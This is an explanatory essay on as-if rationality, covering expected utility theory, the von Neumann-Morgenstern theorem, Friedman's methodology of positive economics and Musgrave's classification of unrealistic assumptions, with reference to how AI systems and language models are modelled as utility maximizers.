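# As-if rationality in economics and the modelling of AI systems as utility maximizers

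## Background: the ideal agent in economics and in AI

As-if rationality is the practice of modelling a person, firm or machine as though it always chose the best option open to it, without claiming that it actually weighs the options. Economists have openly done this since the 1940s. They build a model around an ideal agent, a decision-maker with consistent preferences that always picks the best available option by its own standard, and use the model to forecast how shoppers will respond to a price or investors to a risk. Few economists believe that shoppers do the calculations in the model. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, quotes an early statement of this position from Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1948 that "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". An as-if claim like this one is a claim that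 something behaves as it would if a certain description were true of it, whether or not the description is true.

Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed the ideal agent from economics. At first they used it as a design for machines they hoped to build, and later also as a description of machines that already existed. Economists had reasons to trust it as a model of people and firms. Some of those reasons may also hold for AI systems, while others may depend on features that only markets have. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the model contains.

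### Preferences and expected utility

The model starts with an agent's preferences. An agent prefers one option to another if it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing, and it is indifferent if it ranks the two equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions under which preferences form an ordering. Preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both, so the ranking has no gaps. They are transitive if an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A, which rules out loops in the ranking.

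How demanding completeness is depends on what "preference" means. Many economists work with revealed preferences, which they infer from choices and not from reports or inner states. Preferences in this sense are almost trivially complete, since an agent facing two options has to end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. In that case, an agent may well have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. The difference matters for software that has to print "A" or "B", because it will produce an answer whether or not a judgment explains it.

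When an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a theorist can give each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. This assignment is a utility function. Under these assumptions, the numbers show only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 300.

Order stops being enough once chance comes in. Economists use the word lottery for any option that leads to several possible outcomes with known probabilities. If a lottery L gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is the utility of that outcome, the expected utility of the lottery is

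$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella means staying dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with a utility of 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (utility 0) or walking dry and free if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for being encumbered, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave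 it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which a ranking of the outcomes does not contain.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, showed how to work out the relative sizes of the gaps between options from preferences alone, provided that the preferences cover lotteries as well as sure things. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is varied until the traveller has no preference between them. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

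The method works only for preferences that hang together in the right way. Besides completeness and transitivity, two further axioms are needed:

- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks B between a worse outcome A and a better outcome C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that an agent would refuse every gamble involving it, however small the chance. People who balk at this in the abstract still cross a road, at a tiny risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
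- **Independence.** If the agent finds B at least as good as A, this does not change when one mixes both with the same third outcome in the same proportion. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers "heads Cardiff, tails stay at home" to "heads Bangkok, tails stay at home".

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are arbitrary in the same way as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Utilities therefore cannot be compared between agents.

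The proof follows the holiday example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, each outcome in between matches some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in the agent's ranking. Each lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome. For example, a ticket might give even odds of Bangkok and Amsterdam. Replacing Bangkok with its matching gamble, which has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, gives the ticket a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which is also its expected utility.

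The usual reason given for obeying the axioms is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility will accept avoidable losses. This is known as a coherence argument.

### A representation is not a mechanism

The idea of maximizing expected utility is two centuries older than the theorem, and its older form looks much more like a procedure for thinking. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of a 1738 paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, considers a very poor man with a lottery ticket that yields either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chance. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli thought that the poor man would still do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, because a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper. He proposed that the utility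 of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes utility grow with the logarithm of wealth.

In one example, Bernoulli considers a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg. Five in a hundred ships sink on this route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. Buying it therefore lowers the merchant's expected wealth. Bernoulli found that with logarithmic utility, the merchant should still buy it if his other possessions are worth less than about 5,043 rubles.

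A merchant who really decided in Bernoulli's way would follow the steps Moscati lists: determine the utility of each possible outcome, multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, add up the products, do the same for every other option, and choose the option with the highest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the merchant does no arithmetic. He ranks "insured voyage" above "uninsured voyage" and chooses the higher-ranked option. A theorist constructs the utility function from this ranking afterwards, so it plays no part in the decision. Moscati notes that the two functions can even have different shapes for the same person. Bernoulli's may be concave (each extra ruble adds less utility than the last) while von Neumann and Morgenstern's is convex.

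Someone who saw only the insurance contracts could not tell these two merchants apart, or tell either of them from a third who insured because his father always had. The theorem provides only a representation. If an agent has preferences that meet its conditions, a utility function exists that fits them, however those preferences came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standing objection to reading too much into such theorems, namely that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. An agent that can be represented as maximizing expected utility can also be represented, with other numbers and another rule, as failing to maximize it.

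Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the formula. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, contrasts constructivists, who take preferences as fundamental and probabilities as constructions that summarize a coherent pattern of preferences, with realists, who think the probabilities stand for real psychological quantities that help cause the preferences. An as-if claim requires neither position. Replacing Bernoulli's calculating agent with one that merely ranks lotteries does not make the model much more psychologically accurate. A complete ranking covers every lottery on offer, and Moscati doubts that actual people are aware of them all, so he treats the ranking agent as an as-if model too.

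### The ideal agent in AI

AI researchers began with a simpler notion of rationality. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) traces the field's early foundation to John McCarthy's logical rule that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Few actions outside puzzles are guaranteed to succeed, but expected utility can also rank actions with uncertain outcomes. The paper defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has acquired from its environment.

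The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig uses the same idea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) quotes the textbook's definition of AI as the study of agents, which are systems that receive percepts (whatever their sensors or inputs deliver) and act on their surroundings. A function assigns an action to every sequence of percepts that the agent may have received so far. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) summarizes the textbook's rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Sound reasoning is one way to achieve this, but the definition allows for others.

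Russell and Subramanian distinguished the agent function from the agent program, a distinction economists had less occasion to draw. The agent function is an abstract object, a complete list of what the agent does in response to what it has perceived. The agent program is the code that produces those actions on a particular machine, and many programs can implement the same function. An as-if claim about an AI system is about its agent function. A process model is meant to describe the steps that produce a choice, so it is about the program.

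They also thought perfect rationality was a poor target. Choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They proposed bounded optimality instead, where the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Expected utility is still the measure of "best", but the designer optimizes the program rather than each action.

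The most explicit statement of the borrowing came two decades later, in Parkes and Wellman's *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015). They wrote that AI researchers aim to construct "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent that mainstream economists had treated as a useful myth about people. They named the new species *machina economicus*. If the project succeeds, or comes close enough that describing the agents as rational is useful, they argued, economists' theories about how to design rules and incentives may suit artificial agents better than humans. Their argument depends on that condition, which engineers would work to meet by building agents that fit the model, whereas economists ask whether the model fits people who already exist. In an interview with Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, David Parkes described rationality as "a shared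 construct between AI and economics".

### How a language model is made

Developers build today's most widely used AI systems differently. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, and its developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and a training procedure shifts the numbers slightly so that the fragment that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Usually, the model then writes answers or attempts tasks, and the results are scored by human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The procedure shifts the numbers again to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The developers never write down a list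 of outcomes with a utility for each, and the method does not need one because it adjusts behaviour directly. Nor do they build in a component that looks up and compares utilities when the model answers a question.

Naudé counts loss functions (measures of error that training reduces) and reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions in AI. They are equivalents in the sense that the training procedure optimizes them. A network trained with a reward need not itself choose whatever would bring the most reward, just as the merchant who copies his father is not computing logarithms. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make the related point that when language models appear irrational in psychological tests, they are not failing at the goal of their training, since the testers judge them by a different standard. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model's choices nonetheless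 fit some utility function.

### Prediction, specification and standard

People use the model of an ideal agent to predict behaviour, to specify what a system should do, and to evaluate choices. For example, a chess program's opponent may predict that it will find the strongest move, and prepare for that move. The program's designers may specify that it should maximize its chance of winning. A commentator may evaluate one of the program's moves by comparing it with the best move available.

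A blunder has different implications for the opponent, the designers and the commentator. It shows that the opponent's forecast was wrong. It shows the designers that the program does not yet meet the specification, and they will change the program before they change the specification. The commentator's standard still holds, because the move is a blunder by that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for people: expected utility theory predicts many real choices wrongly, but this does not settle whether people ought to choose by it.

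The as-if debate is about prediction. Friedman held that a theory's assumptions should be judged only by how well they predict. Naudé describes an example from AI, in which Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy treated image-classifying neural networks as if each maximized a utility function subject to a cost for information. This let them predict the classification performance of 200 networks with over 94% accuracy, without retraining the networks or finding a utility function inside them.

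## Friedman's argument that predictions alone test a theory

In economists' standard theory of the firm, a firm that makes $q$ units earns revenue $R(q)$, bears costs $C(q)$, and picks the $q$ that makes the difference as large as possible. At that point, one more unit would add as much to revenue as to cost:

$$R'(q) = C'(q)$$

Economists call the left side marginal revenue, the right side marginal cost, and this way of reasoning marginal analysis. In 1938 and 1939 the journal *Oxford Economic Papers* published several studies that asked businessmen about their decisions. The businessmen did not describe equating marginal cost with marginal revenue. A typical answer was that they priced at average cost and deviated a little when the market forced them to. Richard Lester, an American labour economist, continued the criticism in the *American Economic Review* in 1946, arguing that it would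 be "utterly impractical" for the manager of a plant with many processes to work out these quantities for each factor of production. Fritz Machlup replied in the same journal that year, defending the logic of marginal analysis at length and criticizing questionnaires, and the dispute continued until 1948.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that nearly everyone in this exchange had argued about the wrong thing. Lester had offered some evidence on what the theory predicts, which was how employment responded to a German job-creation scheme and to changes in American minimum wages. Of the other contributors, only George Stigler discussed this evidence. The rest argued about whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost, and Machlup came close to defending the theory as a tautology, which no fact could contradict. Friedman compared the surveys to testing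 theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives, though he allowed that such answers might suggest new hypotheses.

Friedman held his critics to the same standard. R. A. Gordon had proposed that businessmen feel an "irresistible tendency" to price by average total cost, but then conceded that they go below it to meet competition and above it in a sellers' market. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict a claim with those exceptions.

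### The argument

Economists build a theory to predict certain facts, which Friedman called its class of phenomena. For the theory of the firm, the class consists of facts about markets, such as how much the price of cigarettes rises after a tax, and excludes what managers think. To test a theory, an economist deduces a prediction about something in its class that he does not yet know, and then checks it. The prediction may be about the past. For example, a theory may imply that something happened in 1906, and the records may show that it did not. No result proves a theory, but economists gain confidence in it as it survives many chances to fail. They should reject it if its predictions fail frequently, or more often than a rival's.

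Lester and his allies wanted to compare the assumptions directly with reality as well. Friedman replied that no theory could pass such a test, since a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes and the chemistry of the soil. A sensible critic would ask only for more realistic assumptions, but would then have to explain why leaving out a businessman's costs is worse than leaving out his eye colour. The obvious reason is that costs have more effect on what he does. Observing that businessmen differ in both costs and eye colour doesn't show this. The critic has to take each factor into account in turn and see how much the predictions improve. Friedman concluded that judging the realism of assumptions also depends on testing predictions, and so is not a separate test.

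This leads to the essay's most notorious claim, that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Friedman wrote that a theory is important if it explains much by little, picking a few common elements out of a mass of circumstances and predicting from those alone. Because it ignores the other circumstances, it must be descriptively false. He added in a footnote that the converse does not hold, so giving a theory unrealistic assumptions does not make it significant.

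For Friedman, prediction is the only test of a theory, but it does not settle which theory to use. Suppose a tax raises the price of a good by exactly the amount of the tax. A competitive industry that can supply any quantity at the same cost would produce this result, and so would a monopolist with constant marginal cost if the demand curve had the right shape. Friedman held that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of facts. He let economists choose among them by simplicity (how little they need to know to make a prediction) and fruitfulness (how precise and wide-ranging the predictions are, and how much further research the hypothesis suggests), but he admitted that the choice would remain partly arbitrary.

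### Four examples

Friedman began with physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers a distance of

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

in $t$ seconds, where $g$ is about 32 feet per second per second. By this formula, a compact ball dropped from a roof falls 64 feet in two seconds. A real ball comes very close to that, although it falls through air with a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch and not through a vacuum. For the ball, then, 15 is close enough to zero. For a feather dropped from the same roof it is not, and the formula is wildly wrong. A ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet should pass 20,000 feet after 25 seconds, travelling at 800 feet per second and still gaining speed. A real ball takes noticeably longer, and it reaches its top speed well before it hits the ground, even though it starts in much thinner air than the ball on the roof.

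These cases show that no one can judge from air pressure alone whether the formula will work, since the formula does worse where the pressure is lower. Friedman went further. He wrote that the vacuum assumption is false for a feather because the theory does not work, and not the other way round. But as he acknowledged, the law of fall is a special case of a wider theory, which physicists can use to calculate how much the air will slow a feather before anyone drops one. In this example, knowing what the formula leaves out helps them find where it holds.

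Friedman made up a hypothesis about the leaves on a tree: each leaf is placed as if it deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours, knew the relevant laws of physics, and could move instantly to any free position. The hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side, and these predictions agree with experience. Leaves know no physics and cannot move about, but the hypothesis concerns only their density. Friedman preferred another explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun. He said he preferred it because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because it is more realistic.

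Friedman's leaves example shows that a false account of a mechanism can summarize many true predictions. It also shows the danger of ignoring the real mechanism when judging where a hypothesis will work. If someone puts up a wall on the sunny side of a tree, leaves that could move at once would rearrange themselves that afternoon, while real foliage takes at least a season to adjust. Anyone who knows how leaves grow can predict this failure. Yet Friedman said that the leaves' inability to move would not determine where the hypothesis works, and that the kind of tree and the character of the soil probably would.

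The billiard player example comes from Friedman's 1948 paper with Savage. An expert makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, could judge every angle by eye, and could do the calculations instantly. Asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. The prediction that his shots will match the calculation is plausible largely because he is an expert. Friedman was confident in it because players who could not get essentially the same results as the calculation would not be experts. This means someone has already watched them play and picked out the good ones. The example gives no reason to expect such shots from a player chosen at random, or from the same player at a different game.

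Friedman gave the first three examples to prepare for the last, the firm. The hypothesis is that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, calculated the marginal cost and marginal revenue of every possible action, and carried each action to the point where the two were equal. Friedman agreed that businessmen do not actually make these calculations. Part of his evidence was a selection argument. Whatever drives a firm's decisions, even habit or chance, the firm will prosper and expand if it happens to act as a maximizer would, and lose resources if it does not. He gave more weight to the hypothesis's record. He said that economists had applied it to countless specific problems and that the results had repeatedly failed to contradict it. Although he accepted only predictive success as a test, he documented that success thinly. He listed no examples, explaining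 that they were scattered through writings on other questions and had become part of the "tradition and folklore" of the science.

In the leaf and firm examples, a process other than calculation, such as growth in sunlight or the failure of unprofitable businesses, produces the result that calculation would have reached. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, counts the billiard player as a case of selection too. However, bad players are absent from that example because the observer decides whom to call an expert, not because any process eliminates them.

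The falling ball is even less like the firm. Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that assuming a vacuum removes a minor force, air resistance, so that a physicist can study gravity alone, while assuming that firms seek maximum returns names the force that is supposed to explain their behaviour. The profit assumption therefore corresponds to gravity, and the vacuum corresponds to the assumption that firms have no other strong motives. If it is harmless to ignore air when a cannonball falls, it may also be harmless to ignore a manager's sense of fairness, but it does not follow that managers need not pursue profit. Friedman could answer that his hypothesis is about behaviour, not motives. Galileo's law would then give him little support, because the ball really is subject to gravity.

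### How accurate, and for what purpose

Measured and calculated times of fall never agree exactly, so someone has to decide how large an error means that the theory does not work. Friedman gave two standards. One is the accuracy of a rival theory that is equally acceptable on all other grounds. The other applies when a theory is known to predict better but takes more effort to use. The gain in accuracy then has to justify the extra effort, and whether it does depends on the purpose. For a ball dropped from a roof, the more general theory of fall may not be worth using.

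He also regarded the limits of a theory as "an essential part of the hypothesis", and he complained that arguments about realism had led economists to neglect them. For example, he expected that treating cigarette manufacturers as perfect competitors with identical products would give broadly correct predictions of how a lasting rise in the federal tax would affect retail prices. The same model would have given the wrong answer during the Second World War, when costs rose while the government capped prices. Perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the manufacturers made many more while keeping fairly well to the legal prices. Friedman attributed this to each firm's wish to protect its brand and market share, at a time when an excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost to the government.

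He added that economists would doubtless have known beforehand not to use the competitive model for this problem. If so, they presumably relied on what they already knew about brands and firms' motives, since the model had not yet failed. Friedman accepted that such judgment has a place. He wanted economists to make the rules for applying a model as explicit as they could, but thought some of the skill could come only from experience. In his example, a chalk mark on a blackboard can be treated as a line if it represents a demand curve, but must be treated as a surface if someone is colouring a map with it, and as a solid by the manufacturer who sells the chalk.

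Friedman gives assumptions three uses. They make a theory shorter to state, as when "leaves seek sunlight" replaces an endless list of rules for trees in level fields, trees on northern slopes and so on. They can be a convenient way to specify the conditions under which a theory should hold. They can also provide indirect evidence for a new hypothesis by linking it to others that share them. For example, someone may propose that employers discriminate more by race or religion in industries with more monopoly. Friedman expected economists to find this more plausible than sociologists would, because economists have seen the assumption that employers pursue money succeed in other settings.

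Indirect evidence has limits, which Friedman illustrated with basing-point pricing. In this system, every seller quotes a delivered price equal to the price at an agreed place plus freight from there, wherever the goods actually come from. If businessmen seek maximum returns by any means, including monopoly power, they will tend to adopt the system when there are few producers, transport is expensive, demand shifts from place to place, and the law forbids open price agreements. An economist who wants to predict market behaviour treats the motive as the assumption and the pricing system as the implication, and checks whether these conditions and this pricing occur together.

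A prosecutor deciding which firms to charge under American antitrust law has a different purpose. The prosecutor assumes that the pricing system is a deliberate device for collusion, infers that firms using it are in a "conspiracy in restraint of trade", and looks for letters and memorandums that would convince a court. The economist's assumption about the firms' conduct is now an implication that the prosecutor wants to test. Friedman wrote that if the hypothesis succeeds in predicting prices, it will not necessarily succeed in predicting whether there is evidence of a conspiracy. He thought the success justifies somewhat more confidence, depending on how closely related the two classes of phenomena are, but he had no formula for how much.

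### What "unrealistic" means

Nurmi reports in *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions* that the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that Friedman had conflated three senses of "unrealistic". First, an assumption may be unrealistic because it does not describe its object exhaustively. No assumption does, so in this sense Friedman's claim about significant theories does not distinguish them from other theories. Second, an assumption may be false. But a theory with a false premise will tend to yield false conclusions, and a theory that fails its tests can hardly be significant. Third, an assumption may describe something that does not exist, such as a perfect vacuum or a perfectly competitive market. Several of Friedman's examples fit this sense, and scientists often use such constructs, but not because they think less realistic ones make better theories. Alan Musgrave later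 focused on the different roles assumptions play rather than on the meaning of "unrealistic".

Mäki draws a similar distinction between telling the whole truth and telling nothing but the truth. Every theory leaves out part of the truth, and the example of the wheat traders' eyes makes such omissions look harmless. The critics of marginal analysis, however, objected that the theory contained a falsehood about how businessmen decide. An economist can leave out eye colour and still make only true statements about costs, so the fact that all theories are incomplete does not excuse a false one.

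Many economists know this doctrine as the "F-twist", the name Paul Samuelson gave it in 1963. He meant the view that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences hold to a useful approximation, and that the realism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant to its validity and worth". Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, quotes this wording and notes that Samuelson used only the initial because he knew he might be misreading Friedman's intention. Samuelson saw Friedman's sentence about significant theories as the extreme version of the view.

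The logical difficulty lies in the words "some of". Every statement implies itself, so a theory's assumptions are also among its consequences. If they are false, the theory has at least one false consequence, and its defender must explain why that one does not count. Friedman agreed that assumptions and implications can sometimes change places, and his answer was that the false consequence lies outside the class of phenomena the theory is meant to explain. Whether this answer works depends on who defines that class and when. A defender who defines it after seeing the results can protect any theory. Friedman's demand that economists state where a theory works guards against this only if they do so before seeing the results.

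### Instrumentalist, realist or neither

In 1979 the economist Lawrence Boland replied that every critic had been wrong because none had understood that Friedman's essay was a coherent statement of instrumentalism. On this view a theory is a tool, and Hoyningen-Huene explains that asking whether it is true makes no more sense than asking whether a pair of scissors is true. Hirsch and de Marchi, in *Methodology*, take Boland to mean that theories are convenient and useful ways of generating results by logic. If Friedman meant this, his critics needed to show that instrumentalism is mistaken, which they could not do just by pointing out that an assumption is false.

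Friedman seems to have liked this defence. Boland mentions reports in which Friedman called the 1979 article "entirely correct". In the later *Methodological Criticism vs. Ideology and Hypocrisy*, Boland recalls that economists cited the essay as an example of positivism before 1979 and of instrumentalism afterwards. He adds that most of them agree with the position as long as nobody mentions Friedman's name. Even if Boland read the essay correctly, instrumentalism may still be bad advice. In *Methodology*, Hoover (1984) disputed Boland and William Frazer's claim that it is a sound method for practical short-run policy. The philosopher Daniel Hausman later argued that a good record is not enough once circumstances change.

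The instrumentalist reading does not fit all of Friedman's text. Hoyningen-Huene observes that an instrumentalist should be indifferent to whether assumptions are realistic, but Friedman praised unrealistic ones. Friedman also wrote that scientists look for a simple structure beneath deceptive appearances, which sounds more like realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true.

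Hoover finds stronger evidence for realism in the way Friedman practised economics. In a 1963 study of money and business cycles, Friedman and Anna Schwartz imagined a rival to their own theory. They supposed that the production of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen ahead of general business for nine decades, and that it was more closely correlated with consumption than the variable economists normally used. They wrote that even proof of this beyond a shadow of a doubt would not persuade them to adopt a pin theory of the cycle. Their reasons were that pins are a trifling part of the economy, that nobody can conceive of a channel through which they would move the rest of it, and that no serious student of the subject had ever proposed such a theory. Friedman rejected a hypothesis with an excellent record because he did not believe in its mechanism. Hoover concludes that he was a causal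 realist, who wanted to discover the true mechanisms behind the facts, and that by "unrealistic" he meant only that a theory leaves out inessential detail.

A defender of the instrumentalist reading could count the objection to pins as indirect evidence, since it draws on what economists know about causes in other cases. But then indirect evidence can outweigh ninety years of successful prediction, which largely undermines the slogan that assumptions don't matter. Friedman's practice was also hard to reconcile with his rules in another case. He argued that the Phillips curve, an observed tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower, would break down once people came to expect the inflation. According to Marcos Picchio, opponents could have used Friedman's methodological rules against that argument.

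Mäki thinks it is hopeless to look for a single doctrine in the essay, which he calls an "F-Mix" of ambiguous and partly incompatible ingredients. He shows that even "as if" has two meanings in it. A cannonball falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it. Gravity is real, and the only fiction is that it acts alone. Leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight, but they don't actually seek anything. A realist can accept statements of the first kind. Mäki sets aside the second kind to turn the essay into a consistent realist work.

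Hoyningen-Huene traces the method of Friedman's essay to the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal types are deliberately one-sided constructs that researchers use to analyse messier cases. Friedman could have learned about them in Chicago in the mid-1930s, when he attended a seminar in which the economist Frank Knight took students through Weber line by line. The perfect competitor and the pure monopolist are ideal types, and an economist can use them without believing that any cigarette company is either one.

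On this reading, some of the essay's assumptions are idealizations and others are substitutions. A physicist who ignores the air when modelling a fall is idealizing, and she can add the air back later to improve the prediction step by step. An economist who replaces a manager's habits and hunches with a calculation is substituting something of a different kind, and small corrections to the calculation won't turn it back into the habits. Physicists also make substitutions. One model treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, although a nucleus consists of separate particles. The model was accurate enough to help in building the first atomic bombs, and physicists can use it without giving up realism. Hoyningen-Huene agrees with Friedman that predictive success ultimately justifies a substitution. Until the predictions have been tested, however, an economist needs some reason to expect the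 calculation and the habits to have the same effect, and for the firm that reason was selection.

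## Musgrave's three kinds of unrealistic assumption

Friedman and his critics argued about whether it matters if an assumption is false. The philosopher Alan Musgrave asked what economists claim when they make one. Friedman had said that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) argued that Friedman reached this view because he failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is the claim that a factor has too little effect on the result to matter for the purpose at hand. A domain assumption specifies the conditions under which a theory is meant to apply. A heuristic assumption is a simplification that a theorist makes at first and intends to remove later. Economists often word all three the same way.

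### One sentence, three claims

Musgrave's example was the assumption that "the government has a balanced budget", which means that it spends exactly what it collects, as few governments do. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, sets out three things an economist might mean by it. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose an economist predicts inflation from the growth of the money supply, using a model that includes this assumption, and the model predicts 2% for each of three countries. Country A balances its budget and has inflation of 2%. Country B has a deficit of 1% of national income and inflation of 2.1%. Country C has a deficit of 6% and inflation of 5%.

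The economist may mean that whether the budget balances has no detectable effect on inflation. The deficits in B and C do not by themselves count against this, because she never claimed that budgets balance, but the inflation in C does if the deficit caused the extra three points. Friedman's dictum is not true of negligibility assumptions. The statement that the budget balances may be false of every country, but the model predicts well only if it is true that deficits have no detectable effect on inflation. Similarly, Friedman's falling ball is surrounded by air, but the air hardly slows it.

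She may instead mean that the model applies only if the budget is balanced. In that case, C is no evidence against her, because she made no prediction about countries like C. Only a country with a balanced budget and the wrong inflation rate could refute her. Musgrave thought the dictum was the reverse of the truth for domain assumptions. The fewer governments balance their budgets, the fewer cases can test the model, which makes it "less testable and hence less significant". If no government ever balances its budget, no inflation figure can contradict the model.

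Or she may mean that she is leaving deficits out for now and will add them later. No figure from A, B or C refutes this, since she already expects the simplified model to go wrong. Her plan can still fail, because adding deficits may not improve the predictions. Musgrave held that the dictum is not true of heuristic assumptions like this one either. They are useful because they lead to better approximations, which the theorist reaches by replacing the false assumption.

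### How a refuted claim turns into a first step

Musgrave also complained that economists slide from one of these claims to another without noticing. The invented case shows how easily this can happen, even when the sentence in the economist's model stays the same. She starts by claiming that deficits are negligible, which commits her to a prediction for every country. When she sees the figures for C, she says the model was only ever about countries with balanced or nearly balanced budgets. She keeps her predictions for A and B but gives up those for every country with a large deficit. An auditor then finds that A and B had left their pension debts out of the accounts, and that every government, properly counted, runs a large deficit. The model now applies nowhere, so she calls it a first approximation. It predicts nothing about inflation in any actual country until she writes the next version.

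Each retreat can be reasonable if the theorist admits to it. Friedman himself wanted economists to state where their models work. Theorists can also recover the content they gave up. Caamaño Alegre recounts that Newton at first took the pull of the planets on one another to be too small to matter. Once astronomers' observations became more precise, he could no longer neglect it. He could not usefully restrict the theory to planets without neighbours, since the solar system has none. Neglecting the pull became a first step towards the theory of perturbations, which calculates how the planets disturb one another's orbits.

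The economist could do something similar by adding half a point of inflation for each point of deficit. This gives the right answer for C, but it doesn't test the model, because she chose the number to fit C. The new version also predicts 4% inflation for a country with the same monetary growth and a deficit of 4%, which could turn out to be wrong. Until she makes such a prediction, calling the assumption heuristic only protects the model from being tested.

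### Negligible for what purpose?

Musgrave counted a factor as negligible if it makes no detectable difference. This is too strict, since a good enough instrument might detect an effect that nobody needs to worry about. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, calls a factor negligible if its effect is small enough, or otherwise irrelevant, for a given purpose and audience. His example is the assumption that an economy is closed, meaning it has no foreign trade. For central bankers who want to forecast inflation to a certain accuracy, trade is more likely to be negligible in the United States than in Finland, because the American economy depends on it less. For either country, trade is more likely to be negligible if the bankers will accept a rougher forecast.

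Mäki addresses the concern that this lets economists make a claim true by lowering their standards. He says they can write the purpose and the required accuracy into the claim. For example, "Trade changes American inflation by less than half a point" is true or false regardless of what anyone uses it for.

Mäki renamed domain assumptions "applicability assumptions". On this reading, a modeller who assumes no foreign trade claims that the model applies only to economies with no foreign trade, or a negligible amount. Mäki notes that modellers may adopt this reading after discovering that a factor matters in some areas, which is the first retreat in the inflation example. For instance, an economist may find that a model without fairness works for many markets but not for labour markets. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1938 that economics combines thinking in models with the art of choosing the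 relevant ones. Ideally, economists would base this choice on true claims about where models apply, but Mäki observes that they seldom state these claims explicitly or test them systematically.

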